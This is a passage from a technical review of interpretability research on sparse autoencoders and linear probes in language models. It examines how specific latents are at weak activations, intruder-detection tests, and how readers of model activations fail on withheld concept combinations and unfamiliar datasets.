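The obvious remedy is to read examples from a latent's whole activation range. The important measure is then specificity, the share of a latent's activations that occur where the labelled concept is present.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an SAE latent that fired only on apostrophes, at every activation strength. By contrast, the coordinate of the model's activation vector that best tracked apostrophes responded to different things at different strengths. But this check works only for latents that respond to a handful of tokens, and the researchers had searched for such latents.

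Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured specificity more carefully on a one-layer language model. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and chose a few concepts a program can recognize, such as Arabic script, which has its own characters. Of the tokens that activated the Arabic latent, 81 percent were Arabic script. The share was 98 percent at activations above 5 and 25 percent when the latent was barely active.

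Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so even among the latent's weakest activations it is about 190 times more common than in the text as a whole. If the latent fired on every Arabic token, it would also fire on about one in 3,300 non-Arabic tokens. It misses some Arabic tokens, so the true rate is lower. Non-Arabic tokens still account for a fifth of its activations because they are about 770 times more common than Arabic ones.

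Bricken and colleagues also found a matching latent in a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second latent was more specific at the weakest activations. The amount of unrelated firing therefore depends on more than the concept.

A test can also exaggerate how often a latent responds to unrelated text. Bricken and colleagues' DNA latent responds to strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and at weak activations it often fired where the program detected no DNA. When they read a sample of these cases, all but two were DNA. The program had rejected sequences that contained spaces, for example.

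Most concepts have no such program, so one of the researchers graded a wider sample by hand without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. To avoid relying on top examples, he divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and judged a total of 412 intervals separately. The interpretations fit strong activations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some polysemanticity at low activations.

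In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers extended the test to abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations all matched their labels well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A latent for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes in a part to use. The researchers had picked these four because they were easy to interpret, so a typical latent may match its label less well.

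*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, since most activations of the Golden Gate latent are unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the strong activations can all be about the bridge and still be a minority. Someone who treated any activation of the latent as a sign of the bridge would mostly get false alarms.

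Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worry less about weak activations because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's output. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. In a one-layer model, stronger activations should have more effect because a latent's effect on the scores for the next token is close to proportional to its activation. For larger models, the researchers say they have no conclusive argument. Many weak activations from different latents could still add up in a later layer, as small overlaps do.

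### Finding the odd one out

Each of these tests compares a latent with a label, so a low score may be due to a poor label. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by using a task they call intruder detection. The evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that does not. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, so accuracy can be measured separately for each tenth. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

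The researchers tested 56 latents from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with 32 latents active at a time. They picked the intruder, the example that did not belong with the others, 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores.

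Accuracy fell as activations weakened but stayed well above guessing even in the weakest tenth. If weak activations were only the sum of many small, unrelated overlaps, four random examples would have little in common and accuracy would be near 20 percent. Weak activations therefore contain a good deal of signal, at least on average.

The most interpretable latents, which averaged more than 80 percent, stayed above 75 percent even at low activations, while the other groups fell more sharply. This is encouraging for those latents, but it partly follows from how Paulo and Belrose formed the group, because a latent that does badly at several of the ten levels can hardly average more than 80 percent.

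An evaluator could also score 75 percent even if a fair number of the activations were unrelated to the pattern. Suppose the evaluator spots the pattern whenever at least two of the texts show it, and then guesses among the texts that do not fit. If one in seven of the latent's weak activations had nothing to do with the pattern, this evaluator would still score about 75 percent. A less skilled evaluator would reach the same score only if fewer of the activations were unrelated.

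Another limitation of intruder detection is that it compares weak activations only with one another, so a latent that responded to dogs when strongly active and to tax law when weakly active would pass at both levels. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five texts activate the latent but one comes from a different level of strength. If a latent represents a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and the evaluator should score 20 percent, the same as chance.

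In this test, the evaluator, Llama 3.1 70B, saw one text from the weakest tenth and four from the strongest, and it picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. Weak examples are often recognizably different from strong ones, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both on-or-off and monosemantic. When the model saw four weak texts and one strong one, it picked out the strong one only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong text was the clearest example of whatever the five had in common, so the model picked one of the vaguer weak texts. If activation strength only measured how much of one quality a text had, the two tasks should have been about equally hard.

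High scores in such tests do not establish that the network uses a latent. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations, similar to the result for random directions in BERT.

### Latents that account for most of the activation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, claim to reveal polysemanticity hidden by averages that count every latent equally. A few latents account for much of an SAE's activity on any input, and those latents were somewhat harder to explain than the rest. The claim is not about weak activations.

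Their unit of analysis is the latent, ranked by what they call dominance. On one input, the dominance of latent i is its share of the total activation,

ρᵢ = |fᵢ| / Σ |fⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all latents. They average this over many inputs and divide the latents into four equal groups. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents account for 7.8 percent of the total, out of thousands.

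Zhang and Wang scored more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. For each latent, a small language model, Mistral 7B, wrote a label of at most 15 words based on the 20 sequences that activated the latent most. The same model then used the label to rank three new examples with high, medium and low activation by activation strength. Random guessing would put all three in the right order 17 percent of the time. Most of the underlying models had 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and further checks used models as large as Qwen3-32B.

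The ranking was right for 61.8 percent of the examples in the most dominant quarter and 64.1 percent in the other three quarters. The average gap was small, but 65 percent of the SAEs showed a gap in the same direction. The gap reached five to six points for two popular designs that fix the number of active latents, while two other designs had no significant gap. The average gap persisted with longer labels, with different models as labeller and judge, and when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired equally often.

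An experiment on artificial data gives better evidence of what goes wrong. Zhang and Wang generated activations from 128 known concepts, trained 105 SAEs on them, and measured how clearly each latent matched one concept better than any other. Dominant latents matched less clearly in 71 of the 105 SAEs. The experiment used no labels or judges, and no language model that might have learned a broader concept, so the SAEs themselves must have mixed the concepts.

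The study shows less about weak activations than its title suggests. The low-activation examples for each latent are the 20 weakest sequences in the sample, and the latent may not fire at all on some of them. The score also combines all three activation strengths, so it doesn't measure specificity at weak activations separately.

The test excludes rare latents. A latent must fire in at least 80 sequences to be included, which is 5 percent of the typical sample of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. This is a serious gap for the question of false activations, because Elhage and colleagues found that rarer features receive more interference in toy models. Zhang and Wang stress that the scores depend on how well the judging model understands the labels, and that the results do not establish a trend with model size.

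### What makes a latent fire weakly on unrelated text

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible reasons for the loss of specificity, which reduce to four causes. The first three are interference in the network, a mislearned SAE direction and a concept broader than the label. The Golden Gate latent, for instance, may represent San Francisco landmarks in general, with the bridge as the central example, or its activation strength may reflect the model's confidence. The fourth is a poor explanation, where the label, or the program that stands in for it, misdescribes what the latent responds to.

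All four explanations predict that specificity will fall as activations weaken, so we can't use the curves from Bricken and colleagues to distinguish them. In the interference example with 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features and a threshold of 0.5, false readouts pass the threshold by only about 0.02 on average, because the overlaps rarely add up to much more than 0.5. Nearly all the false activations would therefore be at the very bottom of the range.

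A mislearned direction has the same effect. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the true feature would behave inconsistently at low activations. If the angle is 10 degrees and the latent leans towards an unrelated feature, it picks up 0.98 of its own feature's activation and 0.17 of the other's. The unrelated concept produces only weak activations, as it would if the network's own directions for the two features had an overlap of 0.17. With the other two causes, the label fits the strong examples because someone wrote it from them, and it fits weaker examples less well.

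Three tests together could separate the causes: writing a new label from examples across the whole range of activations, training a second SAE on the same layer, and subtracting the weak activation from the network's activation vector to measure the effect on the network's predictions. The table lists the result expected for each cause.

| Cause | New label from the whole range | Second SAE | Subtracting the weak activation |
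|---|---|---|---|
| Interference in the network | Still does not fit | Same unrelated texts | Predictions improve, or stay the same if later layers ignore it |
| Mislearned SAE direction | Still does not fit | Different unrelated texts | No consistent change |
| Broader concept | A wider version of the old label fits | Same texts | Predictions get worse |
| Poor explanation | A different label fits | Same texts | Predictions get worse |

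Subtracting an activation also slightly disturbs the features that caused it. If a feature at value 1 produces a false reading of 0.17 on an unrelated feature through overlap, subtracting that reading lowers the first feature's readout by 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3 percent.

Zhang and Wang describe a labelling system from the research group EleutherAI. Its developers found that labels written only from a feature's strongest activations were too narrow, and that labels written from activations of all strengths scored higher. Poor labels therefore account for some of the mismatch between labels and weak activations, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell at weak activations in the intruder test, which uses no labels.

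The second test is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. According to Zhang and Wang, one study found that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30 percent of their latents, so an investigator might often find no matching latent to compare. The Arabic latent had a match in another model, and the two differed in specificity at weak activations. That difference suggests a cause other than the concept, but its source is unclear because both the model and the SAE had changed.

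Bricken and colleagues ran the third test on a few latents. When they switched off the Arabic latent on Arabic text, predictions of Arabic characters got worse, both near its highest activations and at about half that level. The DNA latent also fired on the characters 5'-, which often introduce a DNA sequence. The DNA program had counted this text as a mismatch, but switching off the latent there made predictions of the following letters worse. Neither check covered weak activations on text that seemed truly unrelated, where interference should appear.

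The closest evidence for interference is still an experiment by Gong and colleagues. They pushed a model's activations along one latent's direction, and later layers responded when this raised the readout of an unrelated latent. But they chose the push themselves and did not start from weak activations on ordinary text. Nobody seems to have applied all three tests to the same set of weak activations, so the share of them that comes from interference is unknown.

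These studies all drew their examples from standard collections or from the model's own training data, so even a complete answer would concern only ordinary text. They cover the weak end of a latent's usual range, and its activation on a rare input may fall outside that range. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, an input with 25 active features at value 1 would typically push the highest false readout to about 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5. If one of those features had value 10 instead, the highest false readout would be about 0.85, close to the 1 that a real feature would give, so an investigator who had learned to ignore weak activations would still take it seriously.

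## Do probes and sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts?

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail on new combinations of concepts in artificial data, where researchers know every concept and can keep two of them from appearing together in training. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a language model. Probes and SAEs for language models also often get worse on unfamiliar text, but the failures researchers have traced had simpler causes than overlap between features.

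### A pair withheld from training

The smallest experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues stores three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and each input contains at most two concepts. The training inputs contain concepts 1 and 2, or concepts 2 and 3. Concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test inputs. The task is to detect whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5, as a safety monitor might check whether something dangerous has passed a limit.

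In the space of concept strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the boundary between yes and no is the flat surface f₁ = 0.5. This boundary bends when the three dimensions are compressed into two. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, with length 2 for direction 1 and length 1 for the others. The strength of concept 2 must not affect the answer, so for inputs with concepts 1 and 2 the boundary is a line parallel to direction 2. Likewise, for inputs with concepts 1 and 3 it is a line parallel to direction 3. The correct boundary therefore has a corner where the two lines meet, halfway along direction 1.

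A linear probe's boundary is a straight line, and the training data cover only the part of the true boundary that runs parallel to direction 2. The probe that fits this part perfectly checks whether f₁ − ½f₃ is above 0.5. Concept 3 lowers this reading, but that causes no errors in training because concepts 1 and 3 never occur together there. In the test, an input with both concepts at 0.8 has a reading of 0.4, so the probe misses it. If the strengths are spread evenly, the probe misses half of the inputs on which concept 1 is above 0.5, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent.

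Other angles change how much concept 3 lowers the reading. If the reading is f₁ − r·f₃, the formulas Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive for accuracy on the withheld pair simplify to 1 − r/2 when r is at most ½, and ½ + 1/(8r) when r is larger. For example, if directions 1 and 2 are 150 degrees apart and directions 1 and 3 are 120 degrees apart, r is 1 and the accuracy is 62.5 percent.

All of these errors are missed detections because the experiment uses angles at which no two pairs of concepts can produce the same activation vector, and those angles always make r positive. Moving directions 2 and 3 to 72 degrees on either side of direction 1 causes false alarms instead. The probe that fits the training data perfectly then outputs f₁ + 0.31f₃, so with concept 1 at 0.4 and concept 3 at 0.8 it outputs 0.65 and gives a false alarm. This arrangement does have collisions, since concepts 2 and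 3 at full strength produce the same activation vector as concept 1 at 0.31. A layer with many concepts has overlaps of both signs, so a withheld combination can cause either kind of error.

An SAE did no better on the three-concept problem. With an extra encoder layer of 256 units, it reconstructed the concepts almost perfectly on the pairs used in training, but it represented every input from the withheld pair in terms of those pairs, which all include concept 2. The SAE can therefore falsely detect concept 2 in an input that contains only concepts 1 and 3.

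### Solving each input afresh

An SAE's encoder is fixed after training and processes each new input in a single step. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. The encoder learns whatever works on average on its training data, including which concepts tend to occur together.

The older alternative is sparse coding, which, like basis pursuit, solves a separate problem for each input. Given an activation vector h and a dictionary D, whose columns are the candidate directions, it looks for the list of latent values z that minimizes

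½|h − Dz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues minimized this objective with FISTA, which starts with every latent at zero and then repeats the same step a hundred times or more. Each step computes the part of h that the latents fail to reconstruct, adjusts each latent according to how well its direction matches this remainder, and shrinks all the latents slightly so that small ones return to zero.

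The repetition matters when directions overlap. Once one latent explains part of h, that part is removed from the remainder, so overlapping latents no longer activate on it. A one-step encoder computes all its readouts at once, so it can't use one latent's activation to rule out another.

When the dictionary is known, sparse coding has no training data to overfit. Otherwise, it has to learn the dictionary by alternating between solving for the latents and updating the directions.

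### Results with up to 10,000 concepts

The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 concepts with random directions, usually with ten concepts active at a time. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the output of every method, again to decide whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5.

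Sparse coding with the true directions reached about 97 percent accuracy on the withheld combinations at every size. The layers were wide enough for compressed sensing to work, so the activation vectors still contained enough information to recover the concepts. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions reached about 92 percent and a linear probe 83 percent. With several thousand concepts, the learned directions were so poor that sparse coding with them was less accurate than the probe. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

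More training data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training inputs, sparse coding with learned directions was right 88 percent of the time, and the linear probe was right 68 percent of the time. The SAEs still did worse than the probe even with 100,000 inputs. With 1,000 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions did better than the probe only when at most about ten concepts were active at once.

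These figures reflect a shortcut in the training data as well as the effect of overlap. During training, an input with concept 1 never contains a concept from the second half. With 100 concepts and ten active, all but about one in 1,900 inputs without concept 1 contain at least one second-half concept. A classifier can therefore treat any second-half concept as evidence against concept 1, and this evidence misleads it on every test input. The 97 percent score suggests that a classifier mostly ignores the shortcut when it can read concept 1 cleanly. When overlap blurs concept 1, the shortcut becomes useful. So the failure needs both overlap and a misleading pattern in the training data.

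### Wrong directions

An SAE could fail because its encoder is too simple or because its directions are wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's learned directions and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true concepts and their best-matching latents, where 1 is perfect. The SAEs scored roughly 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder. On the smaller problems, sparse coding that learned its own directions scored 0.75 to 0.95.

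The learned directions confirm this. With 100 concepts, the directions sparse coding learned had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most of the SAEs levelled off at lower values. With 5,000 concepts, both methods reached only about 0.2 to 0.35. Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference.

An SAE with the wrong directions produces many false activations. On inputs with ten of 5,000 concepts active, a standard SAE switched on about 120 latents, of which about one was correct. Another common design switched on about 300 and got one or two right. A Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, switched on the right number, but almost all of them were wrong. These errors can occur without any mistake by the network, since the activation vectors contained enough information to recover the concepts.

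The researchers conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. That is probably right, but the encoder also contributes to the failure. At 5,000 concepts, sparse coding on an SAE's own directions, with a better-tuned value of λ, raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 in one case. The Top-K SAE was a partial exception when there were few concepts. With 100 concepts, about 90 percent of its directions were close to the true ones, and it scored about 0.87 on the withheld combinations.

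*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs learned similarly poor dictionaries from artificial data in which every concept was active independently of the others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The experiment withheld no combinations of concepts from training, so SAEs can learn the wrong directions even when they aren't tested on unusual inputs. Part of their failure on new combinations therefore comes from a general failure to learn the right features, which new combinations make worse.

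Vompa attributes more of the failure to the encoder, because a one-step encoder is subject to the limit that Garg and colleagues proved for linear readouts with a threshold. Vompa therefore built an SAE that refines its first estimate over several steps, correcting all latents at each step and keeping only the strongest. It recovered more of the true features in artificial data with 1,024 features and 128 dimensions. This doesn't contradict the experiment with fixed directions, because Vompa's SAE learned its directions together with the better encoder.

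The gains were less consistent on real models. In CLIP's image encoder, 16 refinement steps raised the explained variance from 70 to 76 percent. In Qwen3-4B, using the SAE's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.10 before refinement and by 0.13 after 16 steps. Matching pursuit, a different design that selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution, cut the increase to 0.04.

Better reconstruction is weak evidence of better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested matching-pursuit SAEs on large artificial datasets with correlated concepts. These SAEs used the noise from superposition to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. A more flexible encoder can hide a wrong dictionary by compensating for its errors.

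### Tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with learned directions | 92.38% | 95.79% |

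Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks in Gemma and the raw activations on six, but its average lead over the raw activations was less than 0.2 points in both models. The methods ranked in the same order as in the artificial experiments, and the result shows that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 latents. But the result provides almost no evidence about new combinations, because the test texts came from the same distributions as the training texts. The researchers acknowledge this and note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

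Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, which let them control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and SAEs on activations from the same two models and measured how closely each readout followed its concept.

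The probes' performance was steady until the correlation between the two properties reached 0.5 and then fell, though they still outperformed the SAEs up to 0.9. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, performed steadily even when the two properties always occurred together. These results are mildly reassuring, because ordinary correlations between concepts may not matter much. But at a correlation of 0.5, many training sentences still have one property without the other, whereas withholding a combination from training removes every example of it. The decline at high correlations also doesn't show interference, because a probe can't learn to separate two properties that nearly always occur together in its training data, even if their directions are perpendicular.

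### Failures on unfamiliar datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. They changed the language of three datasets. In three others, they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Probes on SAE latents often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

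The researchers traced one failure to a single latent, labelled as responding to living rooms. When it was used to detect the phrase "living room" in English, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on English and did not activate on French.

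They also tested whether the probes relied on latents that only happened to match the training data. A language model ranked eight latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their labels were, and the researchers removed the least relevant. AUC on the unfamiliar data rose by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks and fell on the third. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the change of dataset.

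The simpler explanation is that the latent had always responded only to the English phrase and its label was too broad. Interference could also have contributed, because a French text about a living room is in one sense a new combination of concepts. If the direction for French had a negative overlap with the latent's readout, it could push the latent below its threshold. It is still unclear why a latent labelled as responding to laboratory equipment separated the French examples slightly better than the living-room latent. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the labels need more work or that the test set has some odd regularity, but they did not investigate further.

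Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They trained detectors for this concept in Gemma 2 on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. On similar questions, the best single SAE latents were right about 80 percent of the time and linear probes about 90 percent.

The probe and the sparse autoencoder latents both transferred unevenly to other datasets. The probe and several latents did well on equations with a missing variable, but the probe did badly on questions about celebrities, some with made-up names, and the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The researchers also searched each dataset separately and always found a latent with over 80 percent accuracy, but these were not the latents the original search had picked. The probe's results on unfamiliar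 data varied strongly between ten random samples of the same training set.

These datasets differ in what makes a question unanswerable. An equation lacks a variable, a passage lacks a fact, or a made-up person has no age to look up. There may be no single "answerable" feature, and a direction learned from one kind of question may not work for the others even if no features overlap.

Other work on language model probes also points to ordinary differences between datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that deception probes learn misleading correlations from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

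Kantamneni, Heindrich and their colleagues did not measure the overlaps between features, so interference may have played some part in these failures. But their results are consistent with latents and probes that were too specific to their training data, so they add little support to the prediction that unusual combinations cause false activations. In the artificial experiments, by contrast, the failure requires overlap. If the layer had at least as many dimensions as concepts and the directions were independent, the boundary would stay straight and a linear probe could read concept 1 exactly.

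### Errors of the network and errors of the reader

When two combinations of concepts collide, no method can distinguish them from the activations, and neither can the network's own later layers. Only a change to the network could restore the distinction. If a sparse autoencoder has instead learned the wrong dictionary, the information is still in the activations, and better methods could recover it without changing the network.

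In artificial data, sparse coding with the true directions shows whether the layer lost the information or the reader failed to extract it. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, but an investigator can train a new reader on examples like those the old one failed on. If the new reader does well on further examples, the layer still carries the information and the old reader failed to extract it. The latents that Heindrich and colleagues found for each dataset do well on further examples, so the network still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. If the new reader also fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the reader could have the wrong form or too little training data.

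It is harder to say whether a linear probe's failure on a withheld pair is a fault of the probe or of the network. For an investigator, the probe is at fault, since sparse coding can do better. But a neuron in the next layer also takes one inner product and applies a threshold, and it too learned its weights from data in which some combinations never occurred. If it computes concept 1 as the probe does, the network will act on the wrong value even though the activation vector contains the right one. Several layers together could do better. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative form of sparse decoding, but it is unknown how far language models do so.

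The experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues uses a fixed random matrix in place of a trained network, so it can't show what a trained network would do. Only the methods for reading out concepts learn from data. In a random matrix, the concept pairs withheld from training overlap no more than other pairs. A trained network might give such pairs larger overlaps, as the toy models do, so a combination missing from its own training could cause more interference than the experiment suggests. Researchers could test this by training a small language model on artificial text that never combines two chosen concepts, then comparing the probes' errors with the model's own prediction errors on text that does.
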